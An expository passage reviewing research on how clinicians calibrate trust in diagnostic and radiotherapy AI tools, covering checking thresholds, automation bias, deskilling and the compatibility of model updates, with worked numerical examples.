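Early errors can have lasting effects even on users who weigh every case equally, because those who lose trust may stop looking. Suppose a tool is right 80% of the time. For one user in 25, the first two outputs will both be wrong. If she started at *a* = *b* = 1, her expectation is now 0.25, and it will stay there if she ignores the tool from then on. A user whose first two outputs were right keeps looking, and later errors correct her optimism. In a department of such users, trust would be about right among those who kept looking and much too low among those who stopped. The consultant in Brisbane who usually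 ignored the output and the physician who gave the scribe back may be examples.

### Trust without the right answer

The drone operators and the betting participants learned after every trial whether the system had been right. Clinicians seldom do, so they have to decide for themselves what to count as a success.

*Reporting radiographers' interaction with Artificial Intelligence* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2024) studied 12 British reporting radiographers, who have extra training and write diagnoses from X-rays. Each read 18 examinations of the arm, hand or shoulder. For each one, they gave their own opinion, then saw a heatmap on each image, then saw the AI's diagnosis for the whole examination. They rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 5 after each heatmap and each diagnosis. They had no established diagnosis to compare with, so they could judge the AI's accuracy only by whether it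 agreed with them.

The radiographers tended to trust the AI more when they agreed with it. The correlation between trust and agreement was 0.58 for heatmaps and 0.37 for diagnoses, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. On images where the radiographers had found something abnormal, 46% of the heatmaps highlighted none of the areas they had identified, and only 22% matched them all. But their majority opinion matched the AI's diagnosis in 26 of 30 examinations. A radiographer could therefore lose trust in the AI because of a misplaced heatmap even when its diagnosis was right.

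If a clinician counts the software as right whenever it agrees with her, her trust depends on her own accuracy as well as the software's. The radiologist in the earlier example of 1,000 films would expect the software to be right about 87% of the time. A colleague who misreads 150 of those films would expect only 78% and trust the same software less, although he has more to gain from its help.

Less experienced people may avoid this trap by doubting themselves instead. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025), 54 student radiographers and 40 qualified ones each read three examinations with an AI. The examinations were drawn at random from a set of 21, and the AI was right on only 12 of the 21. During the readings, the students' trust in the AI averaged 3.5 out of 5, compared with 3.0 for the qualified radiographers. The students also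 changed their minds more often.

Trust fell in both groups, from 4.1 to 3.4 among students and from 3.9 to 3.2 among radiographers, although nobody told them the right diagnoses. Rainey and colleagues suggest that participants may have noticed that the AI, or some aspect of it, was inaccurate. Disagreement with the heatmaps may also explain the fall, because the 2024 study found that trust was lower when readers disagreed with them. About one participant in six would have drawn three examinations that the AI diagnosed correctly. Participants also gave their first ratings before they had seen this AI, and only 78 of the 94 gave a final rating.

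Image quality may help users categorize the cases in which an AI errs. In the 2024 study, the radiographers rated image quality below average in all four examinations where their majority opinion differed from the AI's. A user who concluded from this that the AI is less reliable on poor images could be mistaken, because people are less reliable on them too, and without an established diagnosis she can't tell whether the AI or the radiographers were wrong.

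### Knowing why a system errs

Users' trust also depends on whether they can explain an error. *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) reports three studies in which students at Cameron University looked for a camouflaged soldier in pictures of terrain with the help of an automated aid. At first the students considered the aid trustworthy. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the researchers had told them why the aid might err. Knowing the reason increased both trust and reliance, even when they were unwarranted.

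In this work, the reason protected reliable aids from undeserved distrust, but it also raised unwarranted trust. Kim and colleagues are therefore generous in citing the work as evidence that information about a system's limits helps people avoid relying on it too much or too little.

In the edge example, somebody tells the radiologist that the tool mistakes a bright strip at the edge of the film for disease. She can then keep a separate tally for the edge, or she can excuse the 8 edge errors and leave them out of her count.

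| What she does with the 8 edge errors | Trust in ordinary areas | Trust at the edge |
|---|---|---|
| Counts them with everything else | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Keeps a separate tally for the edge | 0.97 | 0.25 |
| Excuses them | 0.97 | 0.97 |

If a clinician keeps a separate tally of the errors, the explanation helps her maintain warranted trust in the tool in ordinary areas and recognize where to withhold it. If she excuses the errors, she feels that she understands the tool better but is worse off in edge cases than before she heard the explanation. A questionnaire that asked only about her general trust in the tool might not distinguish these two responses.

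Excusing errors is more dangerous when a system performs poorly throughout. If 40 of 100 outputs are wrong, the formula gives 61/102, or 0.60. A user who excuses 30 of the errors and leaves them out of the count gets 61/72, or 0.85. Under the 80% rule, she would then accept outputs that she should check.

A useful explanation predicts which outputs will be wrong next. If the explanation is that the system marks the bright strip, the radiologist can test it on the next film with a strip. But "it struggles with difficult cases" fits almost any error afterward, so people can use it to excuse them all. A wrong explanation, such as those PROMAM's users came up with, may reassure people as much as a correct one, and they will discover that it is wrong only if they keep counting the errors it was supposed to explain.

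### What people say and what they do

Most of these results come from people rating their own trust on a scale. Lee and See wrote in 2004 that research on trust and reliance had produced many confusing and seemingly conflicting findings, and the clinical evidence is still hard to interpret.

In *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026) reviewed 140 studies published between January 2015 and October 2025. Only 57 of them explicitly measured trust. Of these, 41 asked people to rate their trust or related feelings such as confidence, 19 used interviews or similar methods, and 17 observed behaviour, such as how often people overrode the AI, with some studies using more than one method. Just 6 compared trust or reliance with whether the AI was right.

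Trust, confidence or willingness to use the AI increased in 28 of the 57 studies. In 11, clinicians' trust matched the AI's competence, and 10 reported overreliance, underreliance or other harmful effects. Strong and colleagues mention studies in which trust dropped sharply after people saw errors, even though the system was performing within its expected range. A user who gives errors heavy weight would react this way, but so would anyone who had expected too much at the start.

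The review concludes that the studies measured trust too differently to establish how large the gap is between clinicians' reported trust and their behaviour, or whether they typically rely on AI more or less than they say. A rise in reported trust is therefore not evidence that clinicians have begun to rely on a system appropriately.

Individual studies show that reported trust and reliance can diverge. In the 2025 experiment by Rainey and colleagues, participants reported less trust in the AI by the end, yet it still influenced them. When it was right, their accuracy rose from 49% before any AI feedback to 63% after its diagnosis. When it was wrong, they followed some of its errors, and their accuracy fell from 62% to 58%.

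The 12 reporting radiographers showed no correlation between trust and willingness to change a diagnosis. This is not strong evidence that trust doesn't affect decisions, because their willingness varied little. In 216 responses, they said 2 times that the AI would change their mind, 35 times that it might, and 179 times that it would not. Trust was also highest when the AI agreed with the reader, which gave the reader no reason to change the diagnosis. Both measures were self-reported, so the study could not show what the radiographers would do in clinical practice.

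Strong and colleagues recommend combining trust ratings with observed behaviour and a comparison between reliance and the correct answers. Researchers could also break these measures down by kind of case, since a radiologist who rates her trust at 3.4 out of 5 may doubt every output a little, or may trust nearly all of them and reject the marks at the edge.

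## How the account guides checking, correction and handover

A radiologist who expects one kind of output to be wrong more often than another still has to decide how much time to spend looking for the errors. She may not find an error even when it is there, and some errors do far more harm than others. A simple rule takes all of this into account. She should check an output when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*,

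where *p* is the chance of an error in this kind of case, *d* is the chance that checking catches the error, *L* is the loss if nobody catches it, and *c* is the cost of checking. The left-hand side is the average loss that a check prevents. Rearranging the rule gives the lowest error rate at which a check is worthwhile:

*p* > *c* / (*d* × *L*).

Suppose missing an error is 20 times as bad as having to do a check, so *L* = 20 and *c* = 1. If checking catches every error (*d* = 1), the threshold is 5%. If it catches only half (*d* = 0.5), the threshold rises to 10%, because she needs twice as many checks for each error she catches.

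She gets *p* from her informal model. Based on the separate tallies in the previous section, she expects errors in 3% of outputs in ordinary areas and 75% at the edge, so with a 5% threshold she checks only the edge. The other quantities depend on the situation. A missed tumour does more harm than a slightly misplaced contour, and a minute spent checking matters more when forty films are waiting. Two radiologists with the same account of the software may therefore sensibly check different amounts.

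Clinicians don't do this calculation in their heads, and the rule also leaves out the harm checking can do. A reader who rechecks a correct output sometimes changes it to a wrong one. If she does this to 2% of the correct outputs she checks, and each such mistake is also weighted at 20, the threshold at *d* = 1 rises from 5% to about 7%.

### Errors that a glance will not catch

Under the rule, clinicians have less reason to check for errors that are harder to catch. If a glance catches one error in ten, it is worthwhile only when more than half of the outputs are wrong. When a glance isn't worthwhile, a better kind of check may still be worth the extra time.

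In the invented month described earlier, the software left 516 films unmarked and 3 of them were abnormal, so *p* is about 0.6%. We assume that missing an abnormality is 1,000 times as bad as spending the time on a glance, and that a full reading takes four times as long as a glance but catches far more abnormalities.

| Check on an unmarked film | *d* | *c* | Average loss prevented | Net benefit |
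|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glance after seeing that there are no marks | 0.1 | 1 | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| Full reading before seeing the output | 0.8 | 4 | 4.7 | +0.7 |

The values of *d* and *c* are invented, but there is good reason to expect a large difference in *d*. Unlike a false mark, a miss doesn't show the radiologist where to look, and she may search less carefully once she knows the software found nothing. To catch misses, she needs to form her own opinion before seeing the software's result, as the Thai radiologists did.

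### How much correction contours need

Radiotherapy departments generally review every AI contour, so the account helps clinicians decide where to look more than whether to check. For *A multi-centre real-world evaluation of AI-assisted organ at risk contouring*, Inverarity, Caswell-Midwinter and colleagues (2026) collected the records of 626 patients from eight National Health Service departments in England. Six of the departments supplied AI contours of organs at risk, the healthy organs that the treatment should spare. The first reviewer of each set of contours graded how much editing it needed, and in some departments a second reviewer did the same.

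| Editing needed | First reviewer (396 sets) | Second reviewer (184 sets) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.9% | 58% |
| Minor | 64.4% | 29% |
| Moderate | 16.2% | 11% |
| Major | 3.5% | 2% |

Even if only moderate and major edits count as errors, about one set in five had one, well above both thresholds in the first example. No set for breast tumours needed moderate or major edits, while sets for prostate and head and neck tumours needed the most. A reviewer who knows this can spend more of her time on the harder tumour sites, but she can't tell from the figures which organ to check, because reviewers graded each set as a whole and the departments used several products. The scale also had no option for rejecting a set and starting again by hand.

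The second reviewers' grades are hard to interpret. If they saw contours that the first reviewer had already corrected, 13% of the sets still needed moderate or major edits after a review. If they graded the original contours, either the two groups of reviewers had very different standards or the departments with a second review had easier cases. Inverarity and colleagues do not report a set-by-set comparison, which would settle this.

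The AI also changed who reviewed the contours. Clinical oncologists, the doctors responsible for the treatment, had reviewed all of the manually drawn contours, but they were the first reviewers for only 38% of the AI sets. Dosimetrists, who plan the radiation dose, were first for 43%, therapeutic radiographers for 14%, and medical physicists and advanced practitioners for the rest. Dosimetrists in these departments probably now see more of the software's uncorrected errors than oncologists do, so they may have the better account of where it fails.

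Reviewing also involves delays that aren't counted in hands-on working time. The AI usually finished its contours on the day of the planning scan, but departments booked review sessions in advance, and the median review took 3 days from start to end, compared with 1 day for manual contours. The median time from scan to treatment was 17 days with AI and 15 without, but the difference was not significant.

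Users disagree about how often they need to correct contours. In *Contouring in transition*, Vorbach, Putz and colleagues (2025) surveyed radiotherapy staff in German-speaking countries, 107 of whom used AI contouring in routine work. Of these, 11.2% said they could accept at least 80% of the organ contours without correction, while 16.8% said 80% needed correcting. The answers did not differ significantly by profession or software product. Differences in how much error users tolerate could explain much of the variation.

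The more favourable estimates are compatible with the English figures, because the survey asked about individual organs and the English reviewers graded whole sets. If each of the ten organs in a set has an independent 83% chance of needing no edit, only about 16% of sets will need no edits. Users can therefore describe the same software very differently, depending on whether they remember individual organs or whole patients.

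### Searching past the suggestions

Records of edits show what reviewers changed, but not how they decided where to look. Levy, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) measured this decision in *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making*. They asked 18 people with clinical training, 14 of them third- or fourth-year medical students, to find medical terms in patients' notes and match each to one of more than 400,000 standard labels. For some participants, the software listed ten possible labels for each term they highlighted. They could pick one or search for a better one, so searching was a way to check the software.

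Participants searched in 17% of cases when the list contained a correct label, and in 82% to 85% of cases when the software offered no correct label. They had evidently learned a good deal about when the software errs from a short tutorial and the work itself.

Levy and colleagues deleted the correct label from some of the lists shown to one group, where the software would normally have included it. This group searched in 73% of these cases and answered correctly in 53%, while the other participants answered correctly in 76%. Some chose a related label, such as "ultrasonography" for a heart scan that they should have labelled "echocardiogram". A group with no recommendations had to search every time and also scored 76%. If 76% of searches succeed, searching in 73% of cases should give about 55% correct answers, so the skipped searches could explain nearly all of the drop in accuracy. The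 participants' account of the software was right about its usual errors, but it led them to check less when the software failed in an unfamiliar way.

In a second stage, the software marked terms in advance and filled in their labels. The median participant accepted 17% of the wrong labels, and individual rates ranged from 8% to 58%. These rates were unrelated to how well people had done the task before. When a patient had a persistent cough, ten people accepted a label for "persistence" in the sense of mental perseverance. Flags showing the software's confidence made no noticeable difference.

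The participants did worst on terms the software had left unmarked. Those who worked with its suggestions marked a median of 58% of these terms, compared with 74% for those who worked without. Everyone who had suggestions said the suggestions made the remaining terms easier to mark, but only one person marked a larger share of such terms than in the first stage. One participant said, "I made sure to double check if there were parts that were not annotated," but that participant's share dropped from 63% to 37%.

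Only three people worked without suggestions in this stage, and mistakes had no consequences for a patient. Still, the result matches that of the breast-screening readers, who missed more cancers on films without prompts, and it suggests that people can't report this lapse because they don't notice it. Levy and colleagues propose an independent reading followed by a comparison, in which one person marks the text without suggestions and a second then adds any terms that only the software found.

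Checking also used up much of the time that the suggestions saved. Compared with people working from scratch, people given suggestions chose a label about 2 seconds faster when the suggestion was right and about 5 seconds slower when its label was wrong. At those speeds, suggestions save time only if more than about 71% of them are right. In the experiment 81% were right, so each suggestion saved less than a second on average.

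### Three departments in one hospital

In some hospitals the radiologist reads the image first, and the software then marks anything she may have missed. The checking rule still applies, but *p* is now the chance that her own reading is wrong where the software disagrees with it. For *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) spent more than 500 hours watching radiologists work this way at a large American teaching hospital. The chest, breast and children's departments each had their own AI tool, and each tool disagreed with the radiologist's first opinion in most of the cases the researchers observed.

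The chest radiologists, who were looking for lung nodules on CT scans, investigated these disagreements by zooming in on the marked spot, scrolling through neighbouring slices, changing the contrast and comparing earlier scans. A spot that continues from slice to slice is probably a blood vessel, while one that ends abruptly may be a nodule. One radiologist checked three marks he had not expected, rejected one and added the other two to his report. Lebovitz and colleagues call this "AI interrogation", in which experts work out how the software's claim relates to their own.

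The breast radiologists mostly glanced at the marks and dismissed them. One said, "I blow so many things off." They each read more than 100 patients' images a day, in under three minutes per case on average, and for years they had seen the tool mark scars and harmless calcium deposits.

The two groups may have thought their tools were wrong about equally often, but a second look was probably more useful to the chest radiologists. They could follow a doubtful spot through a stack of thin slices, which often settled the question. A mammogram offers fewer views, and the breast radiologists found it harder to decide whether an abnormality was malignant than to see it. In terms of the rule, *d* was probably lower for them and *c* felt higher. Dismissing marks without a proper look could also keep their opinion of the tool low. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*,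 a 2024 statement by five radiology societies, calls this tendency, the opposite of automation bias, "algorithmic aversion".

It is less clear how often the chest radiologists changed their diagnoses. *Diagnostic Doubt and Artificial Intelligence* (Lebovitz, 2019), an earlier paper on the same hospital, reports that both chest and breast radiologists rarely did so because of the software. The later paper, which draws on longer fieldwork, reports that chest radiologists regularly did. Neither paper counts the changed diagnoses, so the evidence that chest radiologists looked harder is stronger than the evidence that this changed their reports. Without long-term patient outcomes, nobody can say which department made better decisions.

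In the children's department, radiologists used hand X-rays to estimate a child's bone age, a measure of skeletal maturity. According to Lebovitz, they corrected the AI's estimate in over 68% of cases, although published tests had found that the tool agreed with specialists in over 95% of cases on whether a child's bone age was normal. The tool gave ages in years and months, while the radiologists usually gave whole years, and their corrections ranged from one month to two and a half years. Many corrections may not have changed whether the result was normal, so the correction rate is a poor measure of how often the tool made errors that mattered.

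Some of the variation was between individuals. One senior breast radiologist admitted to skipping the tool when rushed. Trainees consulted it more consistently because they had seen fewer of its mistakes and were less confident in their own reading. Lebovitz also found that opinions of the tools became fixed early.

### When the check fails

A clinician can look at a wrong output and still accept it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, takes its clearest estimate of automation bias from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023). They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks, and showed them ratings that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first 10 AI ratings were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

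The share of mammograms that readers rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong is a rough estimate of *d*, the chance that a check catches the error. The last column gives the resulting threshold for checking when *L* = 20 and *c* = 1.

| Readers' experience | Correct when suggestion was right | Correct when suggestion was wrong | Threshold for checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 25% |
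| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 20% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 11% |

An inexperienced reader who checks in this way catches about one error in five. She needs a different kind of check rather than less checking, such as rating the mammogram before she sees the AI's suggestion.

The figures probably overstate the harm in everyday work. Readers believed they were using a real product, but the researchers had invented its suggestions and made 30% of the later ones wrong. The table also compares right suggestions with wrong ones, so the gap includes any help readers got from the right ones. The ten correct suggestions at the start also gave readers some reason to trust the system. A reader who began with *a* = *b* = 1 in the formula from the previous section would then have expected 92% of suggestions to be right, and she had no reason to lower that estimate if she could not recognise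 the later errors.

*Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a 2026 review for sonographers, describes similar effects elsewhere. In an experiment with chest X-rays, clinicians, including experts, followed wrong AI advice even after the researchers had told them the system was unreliable. Such a general warning would raise *p* for every case but would not help anyone recognise which advice was wrong. The review also reports that an AI assistant in pathology improved performance overall but led readers into errors on hard cases.

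One later experiment partly contradicts the mammography result. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers looked for aneurysms, bulges in the brain's arteries, on 20 scans with and without AI marks. The AI's false positives included harmless variations in the shape of the arteries. Inexperienced readers rated such scans as unremarkable 19 times out of 30 without the AI and 7 times out of 30 with it. For moderately experienced readers the count fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 19.

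Very experienced readers may have resisted these marks because they knew the harmless variations by sight, as the radiologist knows nipple shadows. A wrong BI-RADS rating gives a reader no such feature to recognise. But each group made only 30 ratings in each condition, too few to show that experience fully protects readers.

The order of work may matter as much as experience. In the 2025 experiment by Rainey and colleagues, participants gave their own diagnosis first, and wrong AI diagnoses lowered their accuracy only slightly. The images, readers and comparison all differed from those in the mammography experiment, so this is only weak evidence that forming an independent opinion first helps.

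Some studies may overcount automation bias. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation with trainee radiologists, counted a response as biased if it matched the AI's wrong suggestion. But a trainee who would have made the same mistake without the AI would also match it. Researchers need to know what the trainee would have answered alone to tell whether the AI influenced the response.

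### Handing over the first draft

If checking a class of cases is rarely worthwhile, a department may consider handing those cases to the system. In practice, handover is often partial. For *Implementing AI in Radiotherapy*, Baeza, Hindmarsh and colleagues (2026) interviewed 32 people who drew or oversaw contours at five English cancer centres: 15 radiographers and dosimetrists, 9 clinical scientists and 8 oncologists. The AI drew the first contours of the organs at risk, staff reviewed and corrected them, and an oncologist approved the result. Oncologists still drew the tumour contours.

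Baeza and colleagues call this a "partial discard". Professions have long passed routine work to more junior staff, and radiographers had already taken over some first drafts from oncologists. Here, staff pass the task to the software but still review the result for approval. They were overwhelmingly positive about the arrangement. Many found manual contouring tedious, and one oncologist said, "I don't think our expertise is drawing around lumps and bumps!"

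The interviewees could name conditions under which the AI made errors, such as when it contoured pelvic organs or patients whose anatomy no longer looked typical after surgery. At one centre, a doctor liked to treat some patients lying face down. The software then confused left and right, and once drew the head of the thigh bone as a little square outside the body. A reviewer at that centre knows how the patient was lying, so she can anticipate such errors before she opens the contours. Reviewers at a centre where every patient lies face up would have no reason to learn about them.

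One oncologist estimated that about 75% of contours needed no changes, 25% needed a tweak, and 2% were so bad that it was better to start again. The 2% is close to the 3.5% of contour sets that needed major edits in the evaluation by Inverarity and colleagues, which belonged to the same research programme. The 75% is far above their 15.9% of sets without edits, although the oncologist may have been thinking of single organs, or counting only edits large enough to remember.

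Baeza and colleagues argue that staff accepted the AI partly because its mistakes looked inept. Such mistakes gave professionals a reason to keep control, and anyone who knew the anatomy could see whether a contour was right. This is less true when a spinal cord outline stops a few slices early than when the software draws a thigh bone outside the body. Staff could report in an interview only the errors they had noticed, and the researchers did not compare their accounts with a record of the software's errors.

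Staff also said they reviewed AI contours exactly as they would a colleague's. This may not be the best approach, because a colleague is unlikely to swap left and right, so a reviewer used to colleagues' errors may not look for that mistake.

A chain of approval can also lead each reviewer to check less carefully because someone else will look. The radiographers, dosimetrists and scientists regarded the oncologist as accountable for the final contours. If two reviewers work carefully and independently, and each catches 80% of errors, together they miss 4%. If each relaxes and catches only 50%, together they miss 25%, more than the 20% that one careful reviewer would miss alone. The interviews don't show how often this happens.

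### When experience stops

Staff who review every contour keep learning where the software errs. Suppose a department decides that breast contours are reliable enough to use without review. Its staff then stop seeing errors in those contours, except any large enough to notice during treatment planning. Unless they notice such an error, their estimate of *p* stays where it was at the handover, so they will never resume reviewing under the checking rule.

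The simple rule counts only the benefit to the current case, but a check also provides information about later cases. A department may therefore want to review some outputs even when *p* × *d* × *L* is less than *c*. If the error rate in breast contours rose to 10%, staff would need to review 29 cases to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one error, assuming they recognised every error they saw. If they reviewed one case in twenty at random, it would take 580 patients to reach 29 reviews.

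The cases that staff keep can also mislead them. If they review only the head and neck contours, they see the software at its worst and may come to distrust all its contours. They also see fewer ordinary cases to compare with the difficult ones.

Handover can weaken the skill that checking depends on, which lowers *d*. The senior staff whom Baeza and colleagues interviewed wanted newcomers to learn manual contouring before using the AI, so that they could recognise a bad contour. A few junior staff, however, had only ever contoured with the AI. In the survey by Vorbach and colleagues, 46.6% of respondents agreed that AI contouring would weaken trainees' understanding of anatomy on cross-sectional images. The survey recorded this expectation but did not test trainees.

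The best-known measurement of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for spotting polyps. They compared examinations that experienced doctors performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

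If all of this was lost skill, and the doctors' ability to catch the AI's misses fell in the same proportion, a *d* of 0.8 would drop to about 0.63. With *L* = 20 and *c* = 1, the threshold for checking would rise from 6.3% to 7.9%. Checks would then catch fewer errors, and fewer checks would seem worthwhile, so the doctors would get even less practice.

Critics doubt that the study shows a loss of skill. It was observational, so other things could have changed along with the AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 before the AI was introduced to 1,382 after, including those done with AI. He said the heavier workload could have lowered detection, and he thought it unlikely that such experienced doctors would lose their skills in three months. Detection with the AI switched on was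 25.3%, also below the 28.4% before the AI was introduced. Lost skill alone would not easily explain that, unless the AI was of little help, and a change in workload or patients would explain it at least as well.

The doctors may also have kept their skill but searched less attentively after getting used to help. The remedies would differ, since a doctor who has lost skill needs practice, while one whose attention has slipped may only need a reminder that the AI is off. Researchers could try to tell the two apart by having the same doctors look for polyps in a fixed set of recorded examinations before and after months of work with the AI. Each time, they would warn the doctors that they would have no help.

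## What happens when the system or its patients change

A clinician who keeps her skill and goes on checking carefully can still end up wrong about the errors the software makes. An update can change those errors overnight. New scanners, scanning protocols and kinds of patient can also change them over months, even if the software stays the same.

Suppose a tool reads 100 images and errs on 10, each time at the edge of the image. The radiologist knows this, checks every edge output and corrects all 10 errors, so she and the tool together make none. Then the manufacturer installs a new version. It makes no errors at the edge but errs on 5 of the other 90 images, where she has learned to accept its output.

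| Version | Errors at the edge | Errors elsewhere | Accuracy of the software | Accuracy of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 10 | 0 | 90% | 100% |
| New | 0 | 5 | 95% | 95% |

The software's accuracy has risen by five percentage points, but the radiologist and software together are now five points less accurate. The radiologist also still checks ten edge outputs that no longer need it. Under the 5% threshold from the previous section, she should now check the ordinary outputs instead, because their error rate is 5 in 90, or 5.6%.

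She will be slow to discover this from her own cases. She accepts ordinary outputs without checking them, so she learns of the new errors only if someone else finds them. Even if she heard about every error, the old version's good record would hide the change. After 900 correct ordinary outputs, the formula for expected reliability gives 901/902, or 0.999. Another 90 outputs from the new version, 5 of them wrong, lower this only to 986/992, or 0.994. A fresh tally started on the day of the update would give 86/92, or 0.93, close to the true figure of 0.94. Even a bare notice that a new version has arrived is therefore useful, because it lets her know when to restart her count.

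### Compatibility

In software engineering, an update is backward compatible if older programs still work with it. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, apply the idea to people. They give the definitions in a shorter workshop version, *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019). An update is locally compatible with a user's mental model if the new version is right on every case where she trusted the old version and it was right. It is globally compatible if the new version is right on every case the old one got right, whoever the user is. Few updates meet the global standard in full, so the researchers use a score:

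compatibility = cases both versions get right / cases the old version gets right.

In the example, this is 85/90, or 94%.

That sounds high, but it is the lowest score this update could have had. If the old version is right on a share *a*₁ of cases and the new one on a share *a*₂, both must be right on at least *a*₁ + *a*₂ − 1 of them, so

compatibility ≥ (*a*₁ + *a*₂ − 1) / *a*₁.

Compatibility is the share of the old system's correct predictions that the new system also gets right. If the old system is 90% accurate and the new one is 95% accurate, compatibility can't be below 0.85/0.90, or about 94%. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a doctor who has learned to trust a 95% accurate readmission predictor on elderly patients. The developer replaces it with a 98% accurate one that makes errors on elderly patients. Compatibility can't be below about 98%, even if all the new errors are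 in cases where she had learned to trust the predictor. For accurate systems, the number of new errors is easier to interpret than the compatibility percentage.

The score is also the same for every user, 94% in this example, although the harm depends on what each of them checks. Suppose the five new errors are all on films from the intensive care unit. A colleague who already rechecks every film from that unit will catch them, so the update is locally compatible with his account, but the radiologist who accepts the system's readings of those films will miss all five.

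### Changing Marvin's errors

Bansal and colleagues tested updates in the assembly-line game, in which workers learned which of Marvin's recommendations to override. Each session had 150 rounds, and an update at round 75 raised Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85%. For some workers the update was compatible. For instance, if Marvin had erred on blue squares, it might now err only on small ones. For others the update was incompatible, and Marvin began to err on objects it had previously labelled correctly. For a third group, Marvin's error boundary stayed the same.

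The compatible update improved the team's performance. After the incompatible one, workers did worse than they would have with the old, less accurate Marvin, because they had to relearn when it made mistakes. Their scores dropped at the update and later leveled off.

The payoffs made it hard for an incompatible update to succeed. A worker who knows Marvin's errors perfectly earns 4 cents for each correct recommendation and nothing on the rest, so she averages 3.2 cents a round at 80% accuracy and 3.4 cents at 85%. Over the remaining 75 rounds, the better version earns her at most 15 cents more, but accepting one wrong recommendation costs her 16 cents. If she makes three such mistakes while relearning, she needs 240 rounds to recover the loss.

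The experiment is good evidence that people perform worse while they relearn a system's errors, but weaker evidence that this loss usually outweighs the benefit of an update. A hospital that keeps one version for years has more time to make up that loss than one whose supplier changes the software every month. But Marvin's users saw the result of every decision immediately, so they could find errors in a few rounds that a radiologist may need months to find.

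### Penalising new errors

An updated model is not automatically compatible with the one it replaces. Bansal and colleagues trained one classifier on 200 examples and a second on 5,000, and compared them on three tasks: predicting reoffending, unpaid loans and deaths in hospital. They used two common kinds of model and averaged the results over 500 runs. The second classifier always performed better, but compatibility ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. The lowest score was for one of the hospital-death models, where the second version made mistakes on 60% of the cases that the first had got right.

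A good clinical tool could not score that low unless the update made it less accurate. By the inequality above, a new version that is at least as accurate as the old one can score 0.40 only if the old one was right on at most 62.5% of cases. The first classifiers were trained on only 200 examples and were weak.

To reduce new errors, the researchers changed what the training process tries to minimise. Ordinary training minimises a loss *L*, which is large when the model is confident and wrong. They added a penalty they call dissonance:

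*L*_c = *L* + *λD*,

where *D* equals *L* on cases the old version got right and zero on the rest. A mistake on a case the old version got right therefore counts 1 + *λ* times as much as any other. With *λ* = 2, it counts three times as much.

As they raised *λ*, compatibility at first improved with little loss of predictive performance. Past roughly the middle of the range, further gains in compatibility reduced performance more. Two other penalties, which pushed the new version to imitate the old one's outputs, gave worse results, partly because the old version's confidence was unreliable.

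In the invented example, the penalty might produce a version that errs on 6 edge cases and 1 ordinary one. It would be 93% accurate, compared with 95% for the unpenalised update, but its compatibility and the pair's accuracy would both be 99%. An experienced radiologist would do better with this version, but a new trainee who accepts everything would do better with the unpenalised one, because he never learned the old version's errors. Applying the penalty favours established users, so it is less attractive in a department where most users rotate every few months.

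*Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) tailors the penalty to individual users, so that the new version avoids new errors on the cases each person meets. Its results varied widely. In one test, where the "users" were census categories such as "wife" and "own child", one form of the penalty improved the trade-off between compatibility and accuracy by 71.9% for wives and worsened it by 20.7% for children. Personal versions would also cause a problem in hospitals, because one clinician's warning about the software would no longer apply to a colleague's version.

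### An update in clinical use

The best clinical evidence on an update comes from a cancer hospital in Beijing. In *Real-world clinical impact of implementing and updating a deep learning-based automatic contouring system*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied software the hospital had built to contour rectal cancer scans. Oncologists drew the contours by hand until May 2018, then corrected the first version's contours until December 2024, when a second version replaced it. The researchers included 50 patients from each phase. They also had six oncologists contour 21 further cases, some by hand and some with each version.

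The second version was better on almost every measure. The researchers counted a contour as a failure if its overlap with the final, clinically approved contour fell outside a limit of three standard deviations. The average failure rate dropped from 3.30% with the first version to 0.64% with the second. In the 21 cases, contouring took an average of 41.2 minutes by hand, 21.7 with the first version and 17.0 with the second.

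| Structure | Failures, first version | Failures, second version |
|---|---|---|
| Target area around the tumour | 1.67% | 0.67% |
| Bladder | 3.67% | 0.67% |
| Femur | 3.33% | 1.67% |
| Intestine | 4.33% | 0.33% |
| Colon | 3.33% | 0.00% |
| Perineum | 3.47% | 0.50% |

This update looks much more like Marvin's compatible update than the incompatible one. Failures became rarer for every structure, and the researchers found no kind of failure that affected only the second version. Two senior oncologists also scored the unedited contours without knowing which version had drawn them. They scored the second version higher in 15 of the 21 cases and the same in the other 6. If a score of 4 out of 5 ("minor edits needed") counts as right, the first version was right in 6 cases, and the second was right in all of those too.

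That gives a compatibility of 100%, but six cases are too few to rule out new errors in as many as 39% of the cases the first version got right. A new error in one structure can also go unnoticed in an average score. Still, the result shows that an update can bring large gains without obvious new errors, even when, as here, the developers change the type of neural network as well as retraining it.

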